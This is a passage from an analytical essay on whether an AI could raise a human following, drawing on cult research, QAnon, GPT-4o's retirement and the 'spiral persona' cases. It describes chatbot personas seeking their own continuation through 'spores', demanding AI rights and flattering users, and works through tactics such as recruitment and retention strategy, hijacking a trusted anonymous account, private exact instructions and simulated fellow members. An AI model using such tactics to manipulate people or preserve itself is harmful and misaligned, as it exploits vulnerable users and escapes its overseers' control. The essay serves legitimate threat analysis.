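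An AI's followers would usually start out with no relatives in the group, like the strangers in the doomsday group. If they never met one another, each could leave easily, but one person's departure wouldn't lead the others to leave. Introducing them to one another, as Ruth's chatbot did, should make them less likely to leave. But a few departures could then weaken everyone else's reasons to stay, as happened in Seattle.

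### The arithmetic of turnover

When a group's size is steady, its membership equals the number of people who join each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. Suppose an AI gains 1,000 followers every January and loses half of all its followers every December. Its following will level off at 2,000 during each year, with 1,000 people in their first year, 500 in their second, 250 in their third and so on. The average stay is two years, so multiplying gives the same total.

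The Family's size varied, but a similar calculation gives a rough idea of its turnover. If it averaged 5,000 adults, the number it reportedly had in 1977, over the 25 years, they spent a total of 125,000 years in the movement, or a little over two years for each person who joined.

An AI could talk to new people far more cheaply than a commune can, so suppose it recruits 2,000 a year. Its following doubles to 4,000, but the average stay is still two years, and only 250 people have been followers for at least four years. Suppose instead that it keeps recruiting 1,000 a year but loses only a quarter of its followers each December. The following again reaches 4,000, but the average stay rises to four years, and about 1,270 people have been followers for at least four years. Only 1,000 people leave each year, compared with 2,000 under the first method.

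The better method for an AI depends on the task. Someone who has followed it for three weeks can collect a parcel or sign a petition, so low-effort recruitment is enough for that. Taking a job at a data centre, earning promotion and waiting requires people who stay for years, and faster recruitment increases their number only in proportion to the total recruited. It may even shorten the average stay, since the AI would probably win over the keenest people first and then turn to less interested ones. Faster recruitment would also use up the likely recruits sooner.

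### Who remains and who talks

The committed core that Zablocki described can form even if membership makes nobody more devoted. Suppose that of 1,000 recruits, 900 are casual and have an 80% chance of leaving each year, and 100 are devoted and have a 10% chance. After three years about 80 remain, 73 of them from the devoted 100. A visitor who met only those 80 might conclude that the group had a powerful method of producing devotion, even though those 73 were already devoted when they joined.

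When doubters leave, the group also loses the people most likely to question orders, so those who remain hear less disagreement than they did when they joined. Some of them may stay only because they can't afford to leave. Barker points out that many first-generation members worked for decades with little or no pay, pension or insurance, and often have serious money problems in old age.

People who leave have seen how the group recruits and what it asks of people it trusts, and they can change what outsiders think. Langone recalls that critics' ideas about cults became more nuanced from the late 1980s, when people who had walked out of many different kinds of groups began to contact the critics.

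Former members judge their time in the group differently. Two-thirds of Wright's 45 voluntary leavers said they felt wiser for the experience, and only 9% felt that the group had duped or brainwashed them. In Langone's survey, 44% called the experience very harmful. The two surveys asked different questions, and a person who regrets seven years in a group has more reason to keep in touch with other ex-members, which makes snowball sampling more likely to reach him. Both sets of former members can give useful accounts of what happened, but neither shows how the average leaver feels.

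Leaders used to have some success in keeping ex-members' stories from current members. Barker thinks the internet has made this much harder, because the two groups can now find each other without going through the leadership. An AI's former followers could find current ones in the same way, and they would have transcripts to back up their stories. The AI could reduce this danger by asking only its longest-standing followers for anything incriminating, but by the arithmetic above it might have few of them.

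### When a prophecy fails

Most members leave one at a time, but some events test a whole group at once. The best-known study of such an event suggests that these tests can make believers more committed. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. They told her that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Festinger and two other psychologists, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

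Their book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), describes how the group waited through the night for a saucer that never came. Before dawn Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had mostly turned reporters away now telephoned them with the news. Festinger and his colleagues explained this as a way of coping with dissonance. The believers had given up too much to admit they were wrong, and each new convert would reassure them that they were right. The researchers expected people to respond this way only if they held the belief deeply, had taken steps that were hard to undo, had predicted something specific, saw clearly that it had not happened, and had other believers around them.

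Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed notes from Festinger's papers to argue that almost none of this is true. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's leading follower, sent out an announcement in August. *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently nobody printed it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* published it in September. Before the flood date, members also tried hard to persuade five visiting teenagers, telling them that only 144,000 people would be saved. The book also treats similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery-plot salesman who called, and the book counts this as part of a period of little recruiting. Yet it presents her hour-and-a-half lecture to an air force sergeant on 18 December as an example of the group's new zeal.

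Second, the researchers interfered. The group took Riecken for a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry, and he noted that he could have taken over the movement if he had brought it a message. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said he had doubts and asked for help. "I've given up just about everything," Laughead told him. "I've cut every bridge." Riecken then went back in and announced that his faith had returned. Martin brightened and began to write the message that reconciled the prophecy with its failure.

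Third, the new message did not last. The group soon broke up, and in 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later taught new followers under the name Sister Thedra. They compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, and she does not defend the flood prophecy in any of them.

Kelly's evidence is strong enough that nobody should now cite Martin's group as one that grew or lasted because its prophecy failed. It is less clear that the failure alone destroyed the group, because its leaders were also under pressure from the police and the courts. Martin fled the area, and the Laugheads fought to keep custody of their children. The leaders also kept some of their faith. Although the Laugheads seem to have dropped the prediction, Kelly found no formal recantation by them, and they went on studying messages from space with Martin in Latin America.

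Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, two psychologists who study dissonance, defend the theory against some of the criticism in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a response to a New Yorker article about the controversy. They say the theory never implied that belief always grows stronger after a failure, or that it stays stronger for good. They also cite an experiment in which Christians read an article claiming that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who accepted the article as true came to believe more firmly in his divinity. This supports the theory as an account of how individuals react, but it gives no reason to think that a group can rely on the reaction to keep its members.

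Later studies mostly found that failed prophecies hurt the groups that believed them. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden saw no burst of recruiting in a Pentecostal group after its predicted apocalypse failed to arrive. Robert Balch and his colleagues found that a small Baha'i sect shrank and lost enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less effectively after their own dates had passed. Such groups don't always collapse, however. The Baha'i sect's leader, Leland Jensen, was still predicting disasters in 1995, after setting 20 dates in 15 years.

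Scholars of religion had nevertheless come to believe that groups usually survive. J. Gordon Melton, for example, wrote that times of testing tend to strengthen religious groups. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that survivorship bias misled these scholars, because a group that collapses in a month leaves little for a researcher to study. He adds that even in the published cases, the group most often died out. Two of five groups that Melton gave as examples of survival had disintegrated immediately.

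Kelly also found that groups did better after a failed prophecy if they had based it on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible than if they had relied on a leader's private revelations or psychic powers. An AI preaching its own message would be in the weaker position. It could avoid failed prophecies by never naming a date, but it would also give up an easy way to impress people.

### When the founder dies

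Every group's founder eventually dies, whether or not the group makes predictions. Almost all the well-known founders of the 1960s and 1970s are now dead. Barker observes that another charismatic leader only occasionally takes over. More often, authority moves towards rules and custom, and the group becomes more predictable and accountable. Weber called this process routinisation. It suggests that many groups outlive their founders by becoming less demanding.

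A leader's death can be especially damaging if the group's beliefs rule it out. Members of the Panacea Society, in the English town of Bedford, expected to live for ever. When their leader, whom they called Octavia, died in 1934, the society went through a demoralising crisis, but it survived until its last member died in 2012. The Shakers did better, with most of their growth coming after their founder, Ann Lee, died in 1784.

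Groups can also split over succession or other issues. Barker reports that the Mormons and the Worldwide Church of God have each had more than 400 schisms. The main Mormon body still became a large church, so a schism doesn't mean that a movement is about to die.

These examples can't show how often groups survive a founder's death. They suffer from the bias that Kelly identified in the work on prophecy, because historians remember the Shakers and have forgotten the small groups that broke up when their prophets died. To find out, a researcher would have to list groups while their founders were alive and check on each one twenty years after its founder died.

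### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

For chatbots, the closest equivalent to a founder's death is the retirement of a model that people have become attached to. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu, though many users found the older model warmer. Users complained on Reddit and elsewhere, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring the model back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI soon did so. At the end of January 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, signing petitions, cancelling subscriptions and filling the comments on Altman's public appearances, but OpenAI retired the model anyway.

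OpenAI said in January that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT then had roughly 800 million weekly users, so this could be as many as 800,000 people. The figure is a poor measure of how many were attached to the model, because some of them may simply have liked the way it wrote, while free users who missed it could no longer choose it. If one user in twenty was paying, 0.1% of all users was 2% of those who had the choice. Even so, most subscribers had moved on within six months, although they could still use the old model. The attachment that looked widespread in August had either faded or never been very deep, except in a minority.

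Losing GPT-4o was only partly like losing a prophet. The model had not founded a group or given its users a mission, and most of what they did for it took a few minutes or saved them money, as cancelling a subscription did. A replacement was available at once, and OpenAI said it had used the complaints to improve the personality of its newer models, whereas followers of a dead founder seldom get a successor made to suit them. The episode shows that attached users will campaign for a model, and that they can win when the company has little to lose by giving in. It can't show how many would have made a serious sacrifice, because hardly anyone needed to make one.

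Retiring a model also limits how long anyone can follow it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT 21 months after releasing it, about a quarter of the average time Langone's respondents had spent in their groups. An AI could keep its followers for longer by teaching them that each new version was the same being, though the new version might deny it.

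## Online movements with absent or anonymous leaders

GPT-4o's admirers could never meet the model, and few of them had met one another. Some human movements work in a similar way. The leaders of Twin Flames Universe and Love Has Won were known but taught mainly online. QAnon's followers interpreted messages from an anonymous poster. Other networks, such as the hackers and pranksters who call themselves Anonymous, say they have no leader. If such movements can demand as much of people as a commune can, lacking a body would be only a small disadvantage for an AI with a following.

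### Leaders on a screen

YouTube influencers Jeff and Shaleia Divine run Twin Flames Universe from suburban Michigan and promise to match each member with a perfect partner. According to TV Grapevine's *Desperately Seeking Soulmate* (2023), a publicity notice for a documentary series, the group encouraged members to pursue their exes and tried to influence their sexual orientation and gender identity. These are heavy demands to make over the internet, but the notice was written to attract viewers and gives no figure for how many members complied.

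Love Has Won is limited evidence of how much a leader can get followers to give up through online contact alone. Its leader, Amy Carlson, whom followers called Mother God, broadcast to an online audience, but most of her viewers only watched or bought something. The people who gave up most for her lived with her in Colorado. After she died in 2021, members of her household kept her mummified body until the police found it.

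People in a network without a leader can act together if the task is simple. In February 2008, several thousand people protested outside Scientology buildings in dozens of cities under the name Anonymous. They needed little more than a date and an address. In 2010, volunteers used their own computers to help overload PayPal's website, and American prosecutors later charged 14 people. The network was leaderless in name, but it still depended on a few organisers, who ran the chat rooms and had more say than others over the targets.

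### How QAnon did without a visible leader

In October 2017 an anonymous poster on 4chan, an online message board, announced that Hillary Clinton was about to be arrested. She wasn't, but the poster, who signed as "Q", carried on for three years and wrote nearly 5,000 messages, or "drops", many of them cryptic hints and questions. According to *The Private Life of QAnon* (Moore, Dahlke and colleagues, 2024), followers believed that Q was a group of military operatives helping Donald Trump to overthrow a "deep state" of Satanists and paedophiles, and they decoded the drops to learn the plan.

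Q's vagueness protected him or her from being discredited, as prophets who name a date usually are. If nothing happened, followers could decide that they had misread the drop or that Q had meant to mislead the enemy. They also supplied the proofs that Weber thought a charismatic leader must keep producing, by searching the news for anything that matched an old drop and sharing what they found. With thousands of drops and new stories every day, some matches were bound to turn up.

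Decoding also gave followers something to do together. A follower who linked a drop to the time of one of Trump's tweets had made his own discovery, and others might praise him for it. Decoders who built large audiences told newcomers what Q meant and explained away Q's failed predictions, much as Berg's lieutenants had taught his disciples to read his letters as prophecy. Some of these decoders also sold books or merchandise.

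But no decoder had the authority to settle an argument. Good Authority's *Who supports QAnon?* describes a theory that keeps expanding and has many versions, some of which involve doppelgangers or John F. Kennedy Jr. Berg could have ended such a dispute with a letter, whereas followers would have had to decode any new post from Q too.

### Who wrote Q's posts

Cafiero and Camps (2023), in *Who could be behind QAnon?*, compared Q's posts, known as drops, with the writings of 13 candidates, including Trump. They trained a program to recognise each candidate's writing from short sequences of letters, and it correctly identified who wrote known texts more than 97% of the time. They then ran it over the drops in overlapping stretches of 1,000 words. The closest match for the earliest drops was a man they call Paul F., an early promoter of Q. After Q moved from 4chan to a rival board, 8chan, the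 closest match eventually became Ron W., who helped to run 8chan. Both men have denied being Q.

The evidence for Ron W. is stronger. Paul F. came out ahead only when the training texts included his book. Cafiero and Camps think the analysis with the book is more reliable, because training on his other texts alone mostly led the program to recognise his swearing and racist insults. The program could attribute texts only to the candidates they gave it, so it could not have identified an unlisted author.

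Cafiero and Camps report that the company OrphAnalytics also found signs of two successive authors, but that Q's original photographs all seem to come from one camera, which suggests a single author.

If the author did change, most followers either didn't notice or didn't mind. They trusted an account, and whoever controlled it could tell them what the plan was. An AI might therefore be able to take over an anonymous account that people already trust, instead of founding a movement like this itself. It could copy the account's old style, which language models do well. By the definition used here, the followers would become the AI's once it began to steer the relationship.

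### How many people followed

Estimates of QAnon's support depend heavily on the question asked. Mother Jones' *How big a deal is QAnon anyway* (2020) compared two polls from the same two weeks, one of which found three times as much support as the other. Schaffner's *Survey on QAnon and Conspiracy Beliefs* (2020) asked 4,057 adults how often they could trust QAnon. *Who Supports QAnon?*, by Enders, Uscinski and colleagues, asked people whether they were believers.

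*The Persistence of QAnon* (2022), by the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), counts people as believers if they mostly or completely agree with three statements: that Satan-worshipping paedophiles who run a global child sex-trafficking operation control the government, the media and finance; that a storm will soon sweep away the elites; and that patriots may have to resort to violence to save the country. PRRI did not mention QAnon in its questions. *Unfounded fears about sex trafficking did not begin with QAnon* (Uscinski and Enders, 2021) shows how far a belief of this kind extends beyond the movement.

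| Source | Date | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother Jones, citing NBC News | September 2020 | They felt very or somewhat positive towards QAnon | 3% |
| Mother Jones, citing Pew Research | September 2020 | QAnon was very or somewhat good for the country | 9.4% |
| Schaffner | September 2020 | They could trust QAnon always or most of the time | 7.4% |
| Enders and colleagues | October 2020 | "I am a believer in QAnon" | 7% |
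| PRRI's *QAnon Beliefs and Believers* | March 2021 | They agreed with the three statements | 14% |
| Uscinski and Enders | October 2020 | Elites in government and Hollywood are engaged in "a massive child sex trafficking racket" | 35% |

Uscinski and Enders argue that reports exaggerated the size of QAnon by counting people who held its beliefs for other reasons. Different polls also seem to pick out different people. In PRRI's 2024 data, 29% of people with a high-school education or less counted as believers, compared with 8% of people with a degree. In Schaffner's survey, 6% of people with a high-school education trusted QAnon always or most of the time, compared with 17% of those with postgraduate education. This is partly because nearly three-quarters of that high-school group had heard nothing about QAnon, but those people could hardly have been following Q.

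Even the low figures may be too high. Schaffner asked people which websites they had visited in the past two weeks and included two QAnon sites that didn't exist. Between 2% and 3% claimed to have visited each of them, about as many as claimed to have visited the real ones. Some respondents will report opinions or experiences they can't have had, as people did when they disapproved of the religious movement Gollin invented. People also tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them. The figures could also be too low, because some believers may hide a belief that others despise.

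Browsing records avoid most of these problems. Moore and colleagues collected 21 million website visits by 1,238 adults between August and December 2020. They estimate that 3.7% of American adults visited at least one of 324 QAnon sites. Half of the visitors made no more than two visits, although one made 1,483. About 10% were regulars, which suggests that under 0.4% of all adults were, or roughly a million people, but this estimate is very rough because the study had only five regulars. It also leaves out people who followed Q only on social media, and probably undercounts people who feared the deep state, since they would have been reluctant to install tracking software.

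For most of the people it reached, QAnon was an audience cult in Stark and Bainbridge's sense. Active decoders did more than an audience usually does, but nobody gave them a task or checked that they had finished it.

### What followers gave up and what they did

Some followers' relationships did suffer because of QAnon. Among Schaffner's respondents who always trusted QAnon, 56% said disagreements about it had harmed their relationships with family, and 58% said the same about friends, compared with 7% and 8% of those who had heard of QAnon but never trusted it. These percentages are uncertain because the trusting group had only about 110 people, and some of them may have been respondents who give false answers, such as claiming to visit websites that don't exist.

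Unlike a commune, Q didn't need anyone to leave home, and a follower who fell out with his family over QAnon might get them back by giving it up. But the quarrel can keep him in the movement if other followers become his only company.

A few followers made large sacrifices that nobody seems to have asked for. In June 2018 a Nevada man blocked a bridge near the Hoover Dam with an armoured truck and held up a sign demanding the release of a government report that Q's followers were waiting for. He went to prison, and his devotion achieved nothing for Q or anyone else. A leader who could talk to him might have given him something more useful to do, or told him to stop.

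QAnon followers took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Cafiero and Camps cite research that found that, apart from politics, belief in QAnon was the main thing the people arrested had in common. Q's stories may have helped persuade people that they had to act, but others chose the date and place. Q had posted nothing since 8 December, Trump called his supporters to Washington on 19 December, and other groups organised the rally.

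The clearest case of a high-demand group within QAnon had a leader whom members could meet. Michael Protzman, a decoder who used number codes, persuaded several hundred people to gather in Dallas in November 2021 to see John F. Kennedy Jr., who had died in 1999. Kennedy did not appear, and most of them went home. Dozens stayed with Protzman in hotels for weeks or months. Relatives told reporters that some had cut off their families and handed over money. Years of online decoding had supplied Protzman with believers, but only his presence and a shared daily life turned some of them into something like a commune.

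### When the posts stopped

Belief in the three statements did not fall after Q went silent. PRRI counted 14% of Americans as believers in March 2021 and 17% in September. PRRI's *How Widespread Are QAnon Beliefs?* gives 18% for March 2022. FFRF, a secularist campaign group, quotes PRRI's 2023 figure as 23%, and PRRI found 19% in 2024. The questions don't mention Q, so these figures show that the ideas lasted without him, but not that his following did.

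QAnon's public activity fell after Q stopped posting. The Week's *The QAnon contradiction* reports that, according to an Atlantic Council analysis, QAnon's catchphrases had sunk to a "murmur" on mainstream sites by May 2021. The Atlantic Council attributed the decline partly to the platforms' crackdown, so Q's silence does not fully explain it. Q's account posted again in June 2022, but some followers suspected the posts were fake. By then, the followers who decoded Q's posts had been running the movement without new ones for 18 months.

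An AI that imitated Q could therefore spread beliefs that would outlast it. But a message vague enough to survive any outcome can't be used to get ten people to a particular gate at nine o'clock. To get round this, an AI could post riddles in public and also send exact instructions in private, which Q apparently did not do. Followers could then check or refuse each instruction, or show it to the police.

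The people most attracted to Q might also make poor helpers. Enders and colleagues found that warmth towards QAnon was more strongly associated with narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness than with political extremity. Some of that link could come from careless respondents who give high ratings to everything. If the link is real, an AI that recruited this way would get followers unusually willing to break rules but also unusually likely to cheat one another.

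### Simulated fellow members

Protzman's followers had one another's company as well as his. An AI could try to supply both by running many accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents work towards shared goals in different voices and adapt to people's reactions. They need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

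Some elements of AI swarms already exist. Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which language models changed firmly held beliefs, and they report deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They forecast that thousands of AI personas could join communities, stay for long periods and make a view look more popular than it is, but they call these harms conditional. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) applies the idea to African politics as a "plausible scenario". It relies largely on the earlier paper, so it is not independent evidence that swarms would work.

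The best-known human precedent is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts on Twitter in 2016. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of users saw 70% of its content and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could overcome the cost and slowness of human operators. That would help if the campaign had little effect because too few people saw the posts, but it would help less if the people who saw them already agreed. There is some support for the second explanation, since exposure was heaviest among committed Republicans.

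Those accounts mostly broadcast to strangers, whereas a simulated circle of friends would surround one person. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch put students in groups where everyone else was an actor and asked them to compare the lengths of lines. When the actors all gave the same wrong answer, the students went along with it about a third of the time. This suggests that fake members can put pressure on a real one, at least in person and for an hour. But when one actor gave the right answer, conformity fell by around three-quarters. If Ruth's nine Sunday friends were all personas, none of them would disagree with the group, but her sister could still tell Ruth that she did.

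An AI could also staff a simulated circle more easily than the Unification Church could staff its discussion groups. It could put a single recruit among nine simulated believers. Unlike the smokers at Barrytown, she would have no fellow doubter to talk to. The personas could notice when she missed a Sunday and claim to have made sacrifices of their own.

Members simulated by the AI could not lend a follower a spare room or bring their own brothers and workmates into the movement. They would disappear if somebody shut down the AI. They also can't do physical tasks such as opening a door, so an AI that wanted ten human helpers would still have to win over ten people.

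An AI might do better to mix a few personas into a group of real members. The personas could do things that QAnon's decoders didn't, such as settling what a message meant, giving each member a task and checking a week later whether it was done. The real members would do the physical work and bring in their friends. But they could also compare what the personas had told them, and eventually one would suggest meeting in person, which the personas couldn't do.

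## Chatbot personas whose users spread them

Some people have worked to spread characters that appeared in their chatbots. From spring 2025, some long conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, produced a mystical character that talked about spirals and claimed to be conscious. It asked the user to publish its writings, share prompts that would produce more such characters, and campaign for AI rights. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) called these characters "spiral personas". They are the closest observed case to a following raised by an AI, although their users did less for them than some headlines suggest.

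### Lopez's cases

Adele Lopez, a software engineer, wanted to know what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic. She spent nearly a month looking through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mainly on Reddit. She did this by hand, in case an AI assistant sabotaged the work. Psychosis turned out to be the exception, and some users seemed to have a harmless if odd friendship. But she thought most of the personas did harm, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. She describes a typical case in five stages, each with a month of 2025:

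1. Awakening (April). The user reports that his AI has woken up. In the few transcripts Lopez found, he had often started with a "seed", a prompt from the internet meant to produce such a character.
2. Dyad (May). He introduces the persona on Reddit, usually with a long manifesto it has written, and they begin to post as a pair, or "dyad". The relationship often becomes romantic.
3. Project (June). The pair test and spread new seeds, found an online community, publish manifestos or campaign for AI rights. They may also make "spores", files that describe one persona well enough to recreate it.
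4. Spiral (July). Almost everything the account posts is now AI-written. Users carry messages between personas, which discuss their own self-awareness at length, sometimes in strings of symbols.
5. Recovery (August). More users return to their old interests. What had most often broken the spell was a lie too blatant to believe.

Lopez warned that the timing varied and that she had ordered the stages partly for the sake of the story. Her method also favoured people who posted a lot. She called the project "a very consistent development". But according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*, CivAI, a non-profit that tracked similar cases, found that only about 30% of its personas organised a project. Lopez thought that drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism were the strongest predictors of who was affected. But she had no comparison group of unaffected GPT-4o users, a gap that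 also weakened early research on converts.

### Ten thousand cases and few readers

When a reader asked how many people were affected, Lopez guessed between 2,000 and tens of thousands. She had recorded 115 cases, all on Reddit, and had searched about half of the communities on one list. Another reader pointed out that most people write little or nothing online, and thought there might be a million people with spiral personas if the same was true of them. Lopez's guess is more plausible if the personas were good at getting their users to post, but nobody knows how many users kept their personas private.

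The Verge returned to the subject in August 2026 with *AI bots started a religion*, which outlets in several countries summarised. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul* gives Lopez's estimate as about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025. Phonandroid's *ChatGPT a créé une nouvelle religion qui a déjà des adeptes* makes the estimate sound like a count. Even if the estimate is right, that is about one case for every 19,000 daily ChatGPT users, based on Lopez's figure of 190 million.

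SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi* reports that many of these users got practically no response and were writing for an audience of one. It also gives a likely reason. According to Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, the chatbot told users that they were pioneers of conscious AI and encouraged each of them to found a community and be its spiritual leader, which would leave few people to be followers.

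### Copying, drift or kindness

Lopez's explanation resembles natural selection. Most chatbot characters disappear when the conversation ends, but one that gets its user to post a seed may reappear in a stranger's conversation. If the stranger posts the seed too, the character spreads, whether or not anything in the model intended this. When the spread harms users, Lopez calls the persona a parasite. She thinks the behaviour most likely emerged without a plan, through characters that mostly meant no harm, but she doesn't rule out that some personas act deliberately, or even that they are an AI's first clumsy attempt at taking power.

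Raymond Douglas developed this idea in *Persona Parasitology*. He argues that the thing being copied is a pattern of ideas, which can live in people as well as in models, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind and still belong to a pattern that hurts people. In biology, how a parasite travels affects how much damage it can afford to do. A pattern that depends on a long private relationship needs a user who can cope with daily life, so it should be fairly mild. One that spreads through the training data of future models needs only an uploaded manifesto, and loses nothing if the user then falls apart. Douglas made four predictions:

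- Within about a year, distinct strains appear, some suited to long relationships and others to particular platforms or kinds of people.
- Features that help with copying, such as the wish to continue existing and the demand for AI rights, persist. Decoration such as spirals changes more easily.
- If companies suppress the personas, subtler ones appear within months.
- Cases divide into very mild and very harmful ones, with fewer in between. He was less sure of this one.

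Douglas wrote that if the personas still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. The accounts of The Verge's article describe much the same vocabulary and goals across different models, which counts a little against his first prediction. But they deal mainly with conversations from 2025, and nobody seems to have compared older and newer personas systematically. He would also see single personas using several routes at once as evidence against the theory. The pairs Lopez described often did this, keeping up a private romance while spreading seeds and writing manifestos for future models to train on.

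The timing suggests that the model mattered more than copying between users. Lopez saw a few cases early in 2025 and then a sudden surge at the start of April, which she attributed mainly to an update of GPT-4o on 27 March. Spread from user to user would probably have caused a more gradual rise. SMARTmania dates the surge to just after the notoriously flattering update of 25 April, but that came too late to start the surge Lopez describes. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, many of the accounts went quiet. TechRepublic also reports that Lopez induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that can't have learned it from posts about the Spiral, because its training data ends in August 2024, before the first case she knows of.

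One reader of Lopez's post compared the seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in a way they already could. On this view, a seed triggers a character the model could already produce and contains little information about that character. Particular personas still spread between models by copying, since users carried them from GPT-4o to Gemini, Claude and others.

A feedback loop would be a simpler explanation. The user and the model could each build on what the other has just said and drift together into nonsense. Jacobs (2026), in *Spiralism*, reports that researchers are warning about strange loops of this kind in chatbots. Some evidence supports this explanation. TechRepublic describes Anthropic research in which emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about a model's identity moved open-weight models away from their usual assistant persona, while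 coding and writing tasks had much less effect. Lopez herself found a few personas that opposed the Spiral, and they seemed only to reflect their users' views.

Shared training data might explain why so many conversations reached the same themes, which drift alone doesn't explain. John David Pressman, who has collected odd outputs from language models for years, replied to Lopez that earlier models had also written about recursion, the void and their own self-awareness, and gave examples from 2023. A reader of Douglas's essay suggested that training for engagement explains the rest, because vaguely spiritual text delights some users. This would fit the experiments in which people preferred and trusted flattering models.

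These accounts barely explain why a person would spend his evenings posting for a chatbot. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected that Lopez had ignored what the users believed. Someone who thinks that a conscious being is trapped and suffering will try to help it, and if he is wrong, his behaviour is misguided altruism. Nostalgebraist compared her approach to studying Christianity as an infectious kind of text without mentioning that Christians think it is true.

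Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity explained much of the behaviour, but thought that many users also enjoyed an inflated sense of their own importance that the AI had encouraged. She added that a persona can be a parasite even if its user has good motives, just as an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might feel wonderful. Even if she is right, the user's motives are important for predicting what he will do next. An altruist should stop when he learns that the persona isn't conscious, and might do much more if he became convinced that it was about to die, while a user who mainly enjoys being a prophet might do neither. Lopez worked from posts rather than interviews, so she couldn't tell how many users were of each kind.

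### Whether the users were a following

Many of these cases probably meet the first of the three conditions for an AI-cultivated following, which is that the AI built or steered the relationship. As far as Lopez could tell, GPT-4o was almost the only model that produced spiral personas unprompted. According to Știrile ProTV, this often happened after a user had a long conversation, revealed something vulnerable about himself and then asked what the chatbot believed. A user who started with a seed was already looking for such a character, though the persona could still steer him afterwards.

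The second condition is that followers give up something substantial. Lopez documents users who spent a great deal of time on their personas, and accounts where the persona replaced almost all earlier interests. A few people lost much more. One former user told her about an episode from April to late June 2025 in which they ate and slept little, spent impulsively on books about the occult and wrote a series of blog posts setting out an impossible theory of physics. This person later accepted that it looked like mania. Much of this person's loss came from being ill and did nothing for the AI. No survey shows what a typical user gave up in money, work or friendships.

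The third condition, that the users' acts served an AI's aims, is the most doubtful. According to CultNEWS101 (2025), Lopez told Rolling Stone that the AI says it wants something and persuades the user to do things that achieve it. Many users had seen the same seeds and posts, so the same request appearing in thousands of conversations is weaker evidence of an aim than it would be if the conversations were unconnected. A better test would be to run GPT-4o with thousands of scripted users and no seeds, and count how often it asked them to publish something or campaign for AI rights. If it often asked users who had shown no interest in AI, that would count as an aim. If it asked only those who had hinted at wanting a mission, drift would look like the better explanation.

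Some features of a high-demand group were clearly present. Users' bonds with their personas are well documented. They called them friends, brothers or lovers, and many grieved when GPT-4o first disappeared. There is less documentation of users becoming isolated. The nearest evidence comes from *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, for which Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed people whose chatbot use had detached them from reality. Some had dismissed the worries of relatives and others around them. But the interviewees had not necessarily met a spiral persona, and many users who had met one went online to look for company.

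Some users of these personas found one another online. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes Rolling Stone's description of users "working in tandem" on Reddit and Discord. Nobody has measured how many formed friendships that would survive without their chatbots, but users whose accounts had no readers can't have formed many. The users also had no common leader. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* reports that Lopez refused to call the phenomenon a cult because the AI systems do not act in coordination and people organise themselves around them. The personas shared themes and tended to endorse one another's plans, but each user and persona made up their own doctrine together, and no persona could give orders to another's user.

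Retention is hard to judge. According to SMARTmania, Lopez thinks about half of the accounts are still active after GPT-4o's withdrawal. That would be a high rate for a group that had just lost its founder, but it isn't comparable with Barker's workshop figures. Lopez found people because they were already posting, so she would have missed anyone who lost interest within a week. An active account may also belong to someone who now posts only an occasional poem.

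Almost all of the users' work was producing and spreading text. Some of it was meant for the training data of future models. Lopez advised AI companies to filter it out, but nobody has shown that it has changed a later model. Phonandroid reported 23,892 signatures on a petition to keep GPT-4o, but found no clear link between the petition and the personas. Some pairs wrote plans for replacing civilisation, which Lopez found very silly. None of the projects she lists required a user to break into anything, hand over a password or give the AI money.

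Spores come closest to what a misaligned AI might want from its helpers. Users saved a persona's description and set it up on another company's model, often at the persona's suggestion, so that it could continue after its original model was gone. This copied the character, but a file of a few pages can't preserve GPT-4o's abilities or any aims that depend on its internal workings. Someone would have had to steal the model from OpenAI to save those, which requires far more skill and is far riskier than pasting text into another chatbot.

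## When groups turn to violence or build weapons

None of the users in Lopez's account of the spiral personas stole a model or attacked anyone. Human leaders have got their followers to commit serious crimes. Scientologists burgled government offices, a guru's lieutenants poisoned hundreds of people in an Oregon town, and members of Aum Shinrikyo killed commuters in Tokyo with nerve gas. Most high-demand groups never commit such crimes, so it matters what made these groups different and whether the same would be true of an AI's following.

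### How rare the violence is

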